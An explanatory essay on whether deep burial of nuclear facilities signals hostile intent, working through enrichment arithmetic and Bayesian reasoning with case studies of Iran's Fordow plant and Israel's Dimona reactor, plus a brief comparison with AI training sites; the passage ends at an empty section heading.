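# Deep Burial of Facilities as Evidence of Hostile Intent

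## What does it mean to read a buried site as evidence of intent?

Governments sometimes put sensitive facilities deep underground, often by tunnelling into a mountain, so that bombs dropped from aircraft cannot reach them. These facilities include command posts, missile stores, weapons factories and, most controversially, uranium enrichment plants. Rival governments watch for the digging and often infer hostile intent, reasoning that a state with peaceful plans would build on the surface, where it is cheaper. The best-known example is Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, which Western governments presented in 2009 as proof that Iran wanted a nuclear weapon. Such conclusions can lead to war. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, including Fordow, in June 2025.

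A government that expects an air raid has reason to bury a facility whatever its purpose, so a tunnel might be evidence only of fear of attack. How strongly it suggests hostile intent depends on distinctions that public debate tends to blur, and on some nuclear engineering.

### Capability and intention

A state's capability is what it could do with a site, and its intention is what its leaders plan to do with it. Satellite photographs and inspectors' measurements can establish much about capability. Intention is harder to establish because it depends on a few people who may disagree or may not have decided.

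A state's capability to build a nuclear weapon can grow without a change in its intentions. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) describes how the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb fell from about twelve months to between three and six after Iran began to exceed the limits of its 2015 nuclear agreement. In the same period, the US State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon and had not decided to.

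Intent also comes in degrees. Peter Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* quotes Leon Panetta, the CIA director in 2009, as saying that Iran was at a minimum keeping the option of a weapon open, and that people inside Iran were still arguing over whether to go further. A government in that position has not yet settled on a plan that an analyst could discover.

Capability can still be a clue to intent. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could see an enormous invasion force across the Channel, and they had no good reason to doubt that the Allies meant to use it, because an army of that size in that place has hardly any other use. The intent behind an enrichment plant is harder to infer because the plant can also serve a civilian purpose.

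### Enriching uranium

Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, or isotope, that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90 percent or more.

The usual tool for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge, which the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Operators feed uranium in gas form into a rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin pushes the heavier molecules harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant needs hundreds or thousands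 of them in chains called cascades.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of this sorting. It depends on how rich the starting material, the product and the waste are, and on nothing about the machines. Engineers first give a mixture with a fraction x of uranium-235 a value:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the mass of product times its value, plus the mass of waste times its value, minus the mass of feed times its value. With waste at 0.3 percent, making a kilogram of 5 percent fuel from natural uranium takes 7.29 SWU, and making a kilogram at 93 percent takes 202.

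Those two figures make the gap between fuel and bomb look wider than it is. Someone who already has 5 percent fuel needs only 58 more SWU for each kilogram of bomb material, because 71 percent of the work, by Holdren's calculation, went into making the fuel. The early stages take more work because there is more material to process. A kilogram at 93 percent starts as 232 kilograms of natural uranium, but only about 20 kilograms remain by the time the material reaches 5 percent.

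According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a country that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange them to make either reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that suffice for a bomb. Holdren estimates that a large power reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes about 5,000 SWU. The centrifuges that fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium each year for nearly 30 bombs of the efficient implosion type, or about 15 of the cruder gun type, which needs twice as much.

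A plant far too small to fuel a power station can be large enough to make material for a weapon. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) estimates that Iran's oldest and most common centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers about 0.8 SWU a year. At that rate, fueling a reactor would take more than 180,000 machines. Making enough material for one bomb a year would take about 6,300 starting from natural uranium, or about 1,800 starting from uranium already enriched to 5 percent.

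The size of Iran's enrichment capacity, taken alone, fits several motives. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel its one power reactor, which Russia supplies anyway. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted several things at once: a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff, and a start on fuelling future reactors.

### Declared plants, breakout and secret production

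Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A declared facility is one that the state has reported to the agency. Inspectors measure the uranium that goes in and comes out, and leave cameras and seals to monitor the facility between visits.

A state that wanted a bomb could use such a plant openly, by expelling or ignoring the inspectors and enriching as fast as it could before anyone intervened. This is called breakout, and analysts usually measure it by how long the state would need to make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That measure doesn't include the time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. Davenport and Masterson report former US officials' view that this step might take Iran a further year, while Holdren gives a range from one month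 to a year.

The alternative is to enrich in a plant that inspectors don't know about, which strategists call "sneak-out". According to Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014), the agency could visit only Iran's declared sites at the time. An analysis from the Washington Institute also describes a mixed route, in which a state makes low-enriched uranium in a known plant and then takes it to a small secret one for the last step, which the SWU figures show is the smaller part of the work. Better centrifuges make hiding easier. Iran claims 10 SWU a year for its IR-6 machine, and if the claim is right, about 500 of them could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb in a year, starting from natural uranium.

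In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), James Acton argued that history should lead us to expect the danger to come from secret production. The IAEA had by then found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they were required to report, and none had openly diverted declared material. Acton thinks this choice is rational, because the agency would very probably notice if even a small quantity went missing from a declared plant.

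A list of violators is good evidence of which route violators prefer, but much weaker evidence of what hidden sites are for. Failing to report is itself the most common violation, so some of the uniformity in the list follows from how violations are defined. The list also leaves out any state that hid something harmless and never got caught.

### Burial, hardening, concealment, disguise and non-declaration

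People run these five together, partly because some sites combine several of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | Placing a facility under enough rock or earth to protect it from air attack | The underground enrichment halls at Natanz in Iran, which IAEA inspectors monitored for years |
| Hardening | Any physical strengthening against attack, including burial | A missile silo with a thick concrete lid, in a place that rivals know |
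| Concealment | Keeping a site's existence secret | The centrifuge facility that Iran was running in Tehran, unknown to inspectors, when its programme came to light in 2002 |
| Disguise | Concealment by a false account of a visible site's purpose | Israel's description of its reactor at Dimona as a textile plant |
| Non-declaration | Not reporting a facility to the body or rival that expects a report | Iran's early enrichment experiments, which it owed the IAEA and kept to itself |

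Burial protects a site even after rivals find it, while concealment works only until then. Burial therefore matters most for breakout, where the builder needs a known plant to survive weeks or months of bombing, and concealment matters most for secret production. A builder who digs in full view and admits inspectors makes the plant harder to destroy but no harder to watch, whereas secretly putting centrifuges in an ordinary warehouse hides them without protecting them from attack.

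Whether non-declaration is a legal breach depends on the state's exact duty. Crail sets out two versions of the IAEA's rule on new plants. The older one required a state to hand over design information six months before nuclear material entered the building. The newer one requires it as soon as the state decides to build. An unreported, half-finished plant can therefore be lawful under the older version and a violation under the newer one, and Iran and the agency have disagreed over which version bound Iran. A state outside the treaty may have no duty to report at all.

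### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that states use to judge one another. A signal is something the actor means others to read, such as an ambassador's assurance or a published plan. An index is evidence that reveals something about the actor whether or not the actor wants it known. Biologists make a similar distinction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* gives the example of an injured deer whose limp unintentionally shows a wolf that it is easy prey.

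*Robert Jervis*, Jack Snyder's profile of his colleague, describes signals as easy to send and indices as too costly, or too much a part of the actor's make-up, to fake. It also equates indices with what scholars now call costly signals, but the match is imperfect, because a costly signal has a sender who hopes that others will notice the expense and an index doesn't need one. Whether the expense of tunnelling can work as a costly signal is a question for the theory of such signals.

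Heaps of fresh rock outside a tunnel are good evidence of digging, since the excavated rock has to go somewhere. But inferring the purpose of the digging requires a separate argument. Other traces are more closely tied to purpose. Acton points out that radioactive material inevitably leaks from enrichment sites. If inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 90 percent, they would have evidence of purpose that rock heaps could not provide.

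Indices also become less reliable once the actor knows that others read them, a problem Jervis studied closely. A government aware of satellites overhead can remove excavated rock at night or dig decoys. It can also turn burial into a signal by showing its tunnels on television to convince enemies that an air raid would be pointless.

### AI training sites

An AI training site is a data centre whose chips work together to build a large AI model. Engineers run huge quantities of text, images and computer code through the model and adjust its internal numerical settings, which may number in the billions or trillions, until its predictions improve. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers usually gather many thousands of them in one place, with fast connections, cooling and a very large supply of electricity.

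Rival states might fear such a site much as they fear centrifuges, because the same equipment can serve harmless or harmful ends. A model that writes good software may also be good at finding flaws in the software that runs a rival's armed forces or power grid. Some strategists have a larger worry, that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up the making of their successors and turn a small lead into one that nobody could close. Breakout here would mean a rapid move to decisive AI capability before rivals could stop it.

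No treaty obliges a state to report its training sites to an international inspectorate, so a state that doesn't disclose one breaks no duty like the one Iran owed the IAEA over its nuclear sites. There is also no public case of a state having to judge a rival's training site buried under a mountain.

### The question in exact form

Suppose that an observer thinks there is one chance in five that a certain builder is hostile, where hostile means that the builder plans to use the site for a weapon, or for an equivalent advantage. (A weapon wanted purely for defence counts too, since rivals will fear it all the same.) One chance in five is odds of 1 to 4. The observer then sees a tunnel. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

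likelihood ratio = probability that a hostile builder would dig ÷ probability that a peaceful builder would dig

How strongly a buried site suggests hostile intent depends on how likely a peaceful builder would be to bury it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a builder has a 20 percent chance of being hostile before we learn that the site is buried, and that nine in ten hostile builders would dig. If the neighbours have bombers and have threatened to use them, perhaps six in ten peaceful builders would dig as well. Hostile builders are then 1.5 times as likely to dig as peaceful ones, and finding a buried site raises the chance of hostility to about 27 percent. If nobody threatens the builder and only one in ten peaceful builders would dig, hostile builders are nine times as likely to dig, and the chance rises to about 69 percent.

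Arguments about buried sites usually focus on the numerator of the likelihood ratio, meaning how well a mountain would suit a government that wanted a bomb. Acton's six violators are also evidence about the numerator. The denominator is harder to estimate because it requires guessing what an innocent government would have done in the same place and under the same threats.

Hiding needs its own likelihood ratio, which may be much higher or lower than the one for digging. When a builder has done both, the observer cannot multiply the two ratios as if digging and hiding were independent, because a government frightened enough to dig may also be more inclined to hide for the same reason. The ratio for hiding has to be calculated among builders who have already dug.

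## Why was Fordow taken as proof of a weapons purpose in 2009?

Iran had both buried the plant at Fordow and kept it secret. The governments that exposed it in September 2009 also drew attention to its size and its location on a military base. Because the public learned of all four features on the same morning, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to the conclusion that the plant had a weapons purpose.

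### The disclosure

By 2009, Western intelligence services had been watching the mountain near Qom for several years. According to Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, analysts were trying to work out what some air-defence missiles there were protecting when satellite images began to show heavy excavation. At that stage the mountain was one of several sites under suspicion.

American officials already expected to find a hidden plant. Much like Acton, they reasoned that a government that wanted a bomb would do better to build a second plant in secret, since inspectors were in Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz, which had become public in 2002. The intelligence services went looking for one.

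In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official told reporters why the government had kept quiet about Fordow for years. At a very early stage, he said, "a facility like this could have multiple uses", so they had waited until nobody could deny that it was a centrifuge plant. Even observers who expected the worst did not think that a tunnel proved what the site was for. The official added that his government had had information from the beginning that Iran intended a covert centrifuge plant, but he would not discuss the intelligence behind it.

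Iran wrote to the IAEA on 21 September, before the Western governments spoke publicly. Its letter announced a new "pilot" enrichment plant, for uranium of up to 5 percent, and gave almost no details. American officials said that Iran had learned its secret was out and wanted to protect itself from the charge of running a hidden programme. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would not have informed the agency about a covert plant. The letter is good evidence of openness only if Iran did not know the plant had been discovered, and the American officials refused to explain how or exactly when Iran had learned this.

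Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the IAEA a detailed intelligence briefing in Vienna. On 25 September their leaders appeared together at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. The White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) records Obama's central claim, that "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program". Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, spoke of the "serial deception of many years".

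The officials said at their own briefing that morning that Iran had designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to make commercial sense. They said that for someone who wanted weapons-grade uranium, "enough for a bomb or two a year, it's the right size". The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of talking points, added that the tunnels lay on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran managed the site, but only its most senior officials knew it existed.

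IAEA inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October. The agency's report of 16 November, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades. Iran had installed the mounting pads and much of the piping but no centrifuges. The layout matched the intelligence member states had supplied. Western governments had been right about what kind of plant it was and how big it was, but its purpose was still in dispute.

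### How much could 3,000 centrifuges make?

The claim about size can be checked with the formula for separative work:

SWU = P × V(x_p) + W × V(x_w) − F × V(x_f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste (called "tails") and feed, and V is the value function introduced earlier. Suppose the operators start with natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235), want one kilogram enriched to 90 percent, and leave 0.5 percent in the tails.

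All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in either the product or the tails, and this fixes the amount of feed:

F = (0.90 − 0.005) / (0.00711 − 0.005) = 424 kilograms

That leaves 423 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.240 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Before rounding the masses to whole kilograms, the sum is:

SWU = 1 × 1.758 + 423.2 × 5.240 − 424.2 × 4.869 ≈ 154

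Holdren's figure of 202 SWU for a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent is higher mainly because he leaves only 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. Operators can do less enrichment work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but they then need more natural uranium. A government with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges would probably make that trade.

At 154 SWU a kilogram, 25 kilograms takes about 3,850 SWU, and 15 kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb designed to use less uranium, takes about 2,310. For comparison, a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year by Holdren's estimate. How much uranium 3,000 centrifuges could enrich depends on the output of each machine, and in 2009 experts disagreed about the output of Iran's standard model, the IR-1.

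| Output per machine (SWU a year) | Output of the plant (SWU a year) | 90 percent uranium a year | Time to make 25 kg | Time to make 15 kg | Time to make one year's fuel for a large reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1,320 | 8.6 kg | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 111 years |
| 0.65 | 1,950 | 12.7 kg | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 75 years |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 19.5 kg | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 49 years |
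| 1.5 | 4,500 | 29.2 kg | 0.9 years | 0.5 years | 32 years |

Obama's officials were right that, on any of these assumptions, the plant could not have kept a power station running. It is less clear whether it was the right size for a bomb, since the time needed ranges from six months to nearly three years.

### Too small for a bomb as well?

In Nuclear Engineering International, Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that Fordow was too small for either civilian fuel or weapons. They estimated that it would need close to a century to make a year's fuel for one reactor and over 3.4 years to make the uranium for one bomb. They thought it made sense only with better centrifuges or as one of several similar plants, and Iran announced plans for ten more that autumn.

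David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, disagreed. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009), they put the time at roughly one year per bomb, close to the official American estimate.

Most of the argument was about centrifuge output. Using IAEA data, FAS analysts divided the separative work Natanz had produced over almost a year by the number of machines running and got 0.44 SWU per machine. Albright and Brannan got 0.6 to 0.7 from nine months of 2009 and said even that was too low. They expected 1.0 to 1.5 from new machines at Fordow.

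Part of the difference comes from the choice of production figure. Iran estimated that Natanz had made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) between November 2008 and October 2009. The IAEA's independently calibrated readings showed 814. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, used the calibrated figure and accused their critics of relying on Iran's logbooks.

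Albright and Brannan's stronger argument was that the IAEA's count of operating centrifuges included many that were idle or broken, so dividing total output by it understated what a working machine could do. They noted that daily production had held steady while the count fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that at least half of the counted machines would have to be idle to make an important difference. They added that, by the calibrated readings, output per machine rose only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU over the year.

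The two sides also disagreed about whether Natanz's performance was a guide to Fordow's. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, argued that Iran would have learned from its mistakes by 2011, when the plant was due to open. They seem to have been closer to the truth. Voûte and Lincy later put the IR-1 centrifuge at about 0.8 SWU, and the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates it at about 1. At 0.8 SWU, Fordow would have made 25 kilograms of bomb material in about nineteen months.

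The amount of uranium assumed for a bomb got less attention, though it matters about as much. The FAS estimate was for the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. FAS estimated the tails at Natanz at 0.46 percent, which raises the work to 160 SWU a kilogram. At that rate, a plant with a capacity of 1,320 SWU a year needs 3.4 years to produce 28 kilograms. Changing the tails to 0.5 percent shortens this only to 3.2 years. Also cutting the bomb to 15 kilograms, the bottom of Albright and Brannan's range, shortens it to about 21 months, and raising each centrifuge's output to 0.65 SWU a year then shortens it to 14 months. The amount of uranium in the bomb explains more of the gap between the two estimates than the centrifuges do.

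Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, defended the larger amount of uranium per bomb. A bomb that uses less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly require a test that everyone would notice. The time saved on enrichment would therefore be spent on design. That is a fair objection if design work starts late, but a government can design the bomb before or during enrichment.

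It was also unclear where the uranium would come from. Producing 25 kilograms of enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.5 percent, takes about 10.6 tonnes of feed. Iran's conversion plant at Esfahan, which turns refined uranium into hexafluoride, had produced 366 tonnes by 2009, but this was under IAEA seals and cameras. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2009) concluded that Iran might also have built a secret conversion plant or bought the material illegally. The IAEA's November report identified no such plant.

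The other source of uranium for Fordow was the low-enriched stock at Natanz. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that, starting from this stock, Fordow could make the 16 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium needed for a bomb in about seven months, even if each machine produced only 0.5 SWU a year. But inspectors would soon have noticed the missing uranium, and Iran would have had to finish the bomb before it was stopped.

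Barzashka and Oelrich thought that a government racing to build a bomb would do better to expel the inspectors and use Natanz, which had far more centrifuges. Albright and Brannan answered that bombers could probably destroy Natanz, whereas a plant deep inside a mountain might survive and finish enriching the uranium. In their argument, depth makes a slow plant useful to a government that expects to be caught, provided that attackers cannot close the tunnels for good.

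### Iran's explanation

Iran gave its fullest account in a letter to the IAEA on 28 October 2009, which the agency's report quotes. Iran wrote that the government had set up "contingency centers" for various organisations because of growing threats of attack. Natanz was among the threatened targets, so the atomic energy organisation asked the Passive Defence Organization, which was in charge of these shelters, for one of them and received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007. Iran said it began building a plant there to keep enrichment going if Natanz was bombed.

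Iran's explanation was not absurd. Barzashka and Oelrich accepted that other states had made or hinted at credible threats against its enrichment programme. They also objected to inferring a military purpose from the plant's lack of commercial sense, because the government bureaucracy behind it had already chosen expensive independence over buying enrichment abroad.

Fordow's size is not strong evidence against Iran's account either. Its 3,000 centrifuges were a small fraction of the roughly 50,000 that Natanz was designed to hold, but on 2 November 2009 only 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz were enriching uranium, and another 4,756 were installed but not enriching. As a reserve, Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of the machines then enriching.

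Barzashka and Oelrich of FAS went further and argued that even a purely civilian reserve would look like a bomb plant. Enemies threatened Natanz because it could make bomb material, not because it could make reactor fuel, so a reserve meant to make an attack pointless would have to preserve the ability to make bomb material. Barzashka and Oelrich concluded that its builders would size it around a weapon. If so, an observer can't use the size to tell a weapons plant from a civilian reserve built to discourage attack.

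The deterrent version of this explanation has a problem, though, because a reserve can discourage an attack only if the attacker knows about it, and Iran had kept quiet about Fordow for years. The October letter claims only that the plant would keep enrichment going after an attack. Secrecy suits that purpose, since an enemy can't bomb a plant it hasn't found.

### When did Iran have to report the plant?

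The legal dispute was over Code 3.1, the IAEA's rule on when a state must report a new plant. In 2003 Iran accepted the newer version, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the older six-month rule.

Under that rule, Iran had reported Fordow early. Crail writes that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters Iran had given eighteen months' notice and that other governments should appreciate this. The IAEA's legal adviser had already stated in March 2009 that neither side could change such provisions alone. The agency concluded in November that the newer rule still applied, so Iran had failed to meet its obligation even if it had decided to build Fordow when it claimed.

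If Iran had decided to build Fordow before it changed the disclosure rule it followed, it would have broken its obligations even by its own interpretation. Iran dated the decision to the second half of 2007, a few months after the change. American officials insisted that construction had begun before then. Satellite images that the IAEA had bought showed building work between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006, and several member states told the agency that the design dated from 2006. But the images could not establish when Iran decided to put centrifuges in the tunnels, and Iran maintained that the tunnels had first served another purpose.

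Iran's failure to declare Fordow on time was weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because Iran was refusing to apply the newer rule to anything. In the same report, the IAEA found that Iran had also broken that rule by sending design information late for Darkhovin, a planned nuclear power station. The concealment of Fordow was stronger evidence, because Iran had publicly announced Darkhovin.

The construction also defied the UN Security Council, which had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work. Iran's open expansion of Natanz defied the same demand.

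### Did American intelligence call it proof?

The administration's public language was stronger than its intelligence agencies' formal position. In 2007 those agencies had judged that Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. On 25 September 2009 the government issued questions and answers that repeated this judgement, and Crail quotes the statement that "in and of itself the information on this facility does not contradict" it.

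The 2007 US intelligence estimate judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009), a report for the US Congress, gives the estimate's definition of such a programme, which includes covert enrichment. If Iran had resumed work on a secret enrichment plant for weapons in 2006, the halt had ended. Iran may instead have been building an option without having decided whether to use it, which would fit the estimate's description of Iran as keeping the option open.

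Within weeks, many American and European intelligence officials were increasingly convinced that Iran had intended the site explicitly for producing weapons uranium, according to the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*. Two former senior US officials said the discovery had undermined the assumption that Iran had given up plans to enrich uranium in secret.

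### The archive

Better evidence about the plant's origin appeared in 2018, when Israel seized a large collection of Iranian documents from Tehran. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Mossad files show underground Iran nuke facility older than admitted* credits the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with the operation. The documents concerned the Amad Plan, an early-2000s programme to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry.

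In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) matched a photograph from Iran's nuclear archive to the site near Qom. The photograph showed support buildings for an enrichment plant, and they dated it to 2004 or earlier. Al Ghadir was the project's name in archive documents. They concluded that its original purpose was to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. The Institute for Science and International Security had earlier reported that an Amad drawing of a tunnel complex matched Fordow's entrances and expected layout.

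If the documents are genuine, they seriously undermine Iran's claim that the site became an enrichment project only in 2007. They also show that one of the institute's own assessments was wrong. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reports that Brannan examined images from 2004 and 2005 and concluded in 2009 that the tunnels had originally belonged to the military and that nobody was yet building a uranium plant there. Iran also gave inconsistent dates. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of its atomic energy organisation, said in autumn 2009 that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008, while the letter to the IAEA gave 2007.

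The evidence comes from parties with a stake in the matter. Israel regards Iran's nuclear programme as a mortal threat and chose what to share, and Albright had been a party to the 2009 dispute. Iran had already dismissed an earlier set of documents about weapons work as fabrications. Nine years before the seizure, the IAEA's satellite images had shown construction between 2002 and 2004, but this independently supports only the dates. To judge the plant's purpose, outsiders depend on the documents and the people who interpreted them.

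The archive also bears on the dispute over Fordow's size. Barzashka had argued that Iran would have planned the plant around the actual performance of its centrifuges. But the main plant at Natanz began operating only in February 2007, so anyone designing Fordow in the early 2000s, or even in 2006, had to rely largely on the machines' expected performance. Iran Watch estimated the IR-1's capacity at 2 SWU a year. At that rate, 3,000 machines would make about 39 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, enough for one and a half bombs at 25 kilograms each, which agrees with the archive study and the "bomb or two" of the 2009 briefing. The FAS calculation may well have been right about what the plant could do in 2009 but a poor guide to what its designers had intended.

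This evidence does not settle what Iran's leaders intended in September 2009. The Amad documents describe a plan from the early 2000s, and the gap in construction between 2004 and 2006 fits the American judgement that the weapons programme stopped in 2003. When work resumed, Iran may have been reviving the old plan, finding a use for an expensive excavation, or keeping open the option of building weapons. The 2009 reading looks right about the plant's origin and about Iran wanting at least that option, but the archive cannot show that anyone had decided to use it.

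### Which clue mattered most?

Fordow was too small for the normal purpose of an enrichment plant, which is to make fuel for power reactors. Even on Albright and Brannan's most generous assumption about its centrifuges, it would have needed about three decades to make one year's fuel for a large reactor. Obama's sentence went further and implied that no peaceful plant would be this small, but a backup plant for Natanz might well have been.

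The number of centrifuges is also a poor measure of how much a plant could enrich. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it could refit Fordow with more advanced models. FDD's *Iran to Significantly Increase Nuclear Enrichment Plant's Breakout Capability* (2024) reports Albright's estimate that adding nearly 1,400 advanced centrifuges would raise the plant's capacity by 360 percent.

Fordow's secrecy deserves the most weight. A weapons plant of this kind has to stay secret while it runs, because it works so slowly that others could stop it once they knew about it, unless the rock above gave it a great deal of protection. A civilian backup plant could stay secret only until it received uranium, which would come from stocks that inspectors measure. Iran in effect claimed that it would have declared Fordow before then. Because the site was exposed first, nobody could see whether it would have, and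 observers had to judge the claim by Iran's record. Iran had hidden Natanz until others revealed it, and had kept Fordow secret from most of its own atomic energy organisation.

Fordow's location on a Revolutionary Guard base adds little to the case for a weapons purpose. If the government was allocating military shelters, as Iran claimed, a military base would be an expected place for the reserve plant. The base did help keep the plant secret, but that secrecy shouldn't be counted as evidence twice.

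Fordow's depth was the weakest evidence of intent. Natanz was underground too, and American officials were content to say that they knew what was going on there because inspectors visited it. Building Fordow inside a mountain increased the danger if Iran did decide to build a bomb, since the plant would be hard to stop. That danger remained after the plant's existence became public. The National (2025) reports that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow before the United States bombed it in June 2025.

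The case against Fordow depended more on its secrecy than on its depth. The officials in Pittsburgh could have given almost the same briefing if Iran had hidden the same 3,000 machines in an ordinary warehouse. Their case would have been much harder to make if Iran had dug the same tunnels with IAEA cameras running from the first day, because they could have pointed only to the plant's oddly small size and the amount of rock above it.

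## What did Washington conclude when it found Israel's disguised reactor?

In the late 1950s Israel began building a nuclear reactor in the Negev desert, near the town of Dimona, and an Israeli official told American diplomats that the site was a textile plant. By December 1960 American intelligence agencies had rejected this story and concluded that Israel wanted plutonium for weapons. They were right, and Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967. As at Fordow, much of the inference was based on secrecy. The case also shows how Washington responds when it reaches such a conclusion about a friendly country.

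### Plutonium from a reactor

A reactor gives a country a way to make a bomb without an enrichment plant. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over several days, and plutonium-239 can also fuel a bomb. A reactor running on natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. At that rate, a 100-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year makes about 30 kilograms a year, compared with the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

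The plutonium can't be used in a bomb while it is still mixed into the spent fuel. Because the fuel is intensely radioactive, workers behind heavy shielding have to dissolve it and extract the plutonium chemically, in a separation (or reprocessing) plant. Research reactors rarely need such a plant, so whether Dimona had one was the best available test of its purpose.

### Two years of missed clues

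*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reconstructs the discovery from declassified documents. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion started Israel's nuclear programme in 1955 and put Shimon Peres, a young defence official, in charge. Peres signed a secret agreement with France in October 1957, and excavation began early the next year. Norway agreed in 1959 to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which slows the neutrons in some types of reactor.

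The United States may have photographed the excavation almost at once. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that a U-2 spy plane took pictures of the site in 1958 and that analysts thought it was probably nuclear. By his account, neither President Eisenhower nor Lewis Strauss reacted when the centre's director showed them the pictures. Strauss was head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme. No released document confirms Brugioni's account.

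Washington already had other clues. In April 1958 Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, told the American embassy that Israel was planning an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small one at Soreq that an American company was building openly. In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told an AEC official about the heavy water, but the memorandum never went above mid-level officials. That same year analysts dismissed an intelligence report about the Negev site because, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, other claims in it were plainly false.

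The first tip that anyone followed up came in late July 1960, when an employee of the company that had built the Soreq reactor told embassy officials that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba, in the Negev. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The CIA drew up technical questions, which the State Department sent to the embassies in October, marked as routine. In Paris, a French atomic energy official denied that his organisation was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was true only in the narrow sense that Dimona was not a power reactor.

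Better evidence came from Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan who visited Israel that November as a consultant. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. Someone at the Weizmann Institute, a research centre, also let slip in front of him that one laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg told American officials this on 1 December.

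The intelligence agencies then examined why they had been so slow. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blames poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence. The committee thought the agencies could have understood the project at least a year earlier. John Hadden, who later ran the CIA's station in Tel Aviv, suspected that officials sympathetic to Israel had held reports back. But some of the failure looks like ordinary muddle, since someone had filed the embassy's 1958 report under general research instead of nuclear energy. The post-mortem doesn't mention the U-2 flights, so it doesn't show whether Eisenhower already knew.

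### The cover stories

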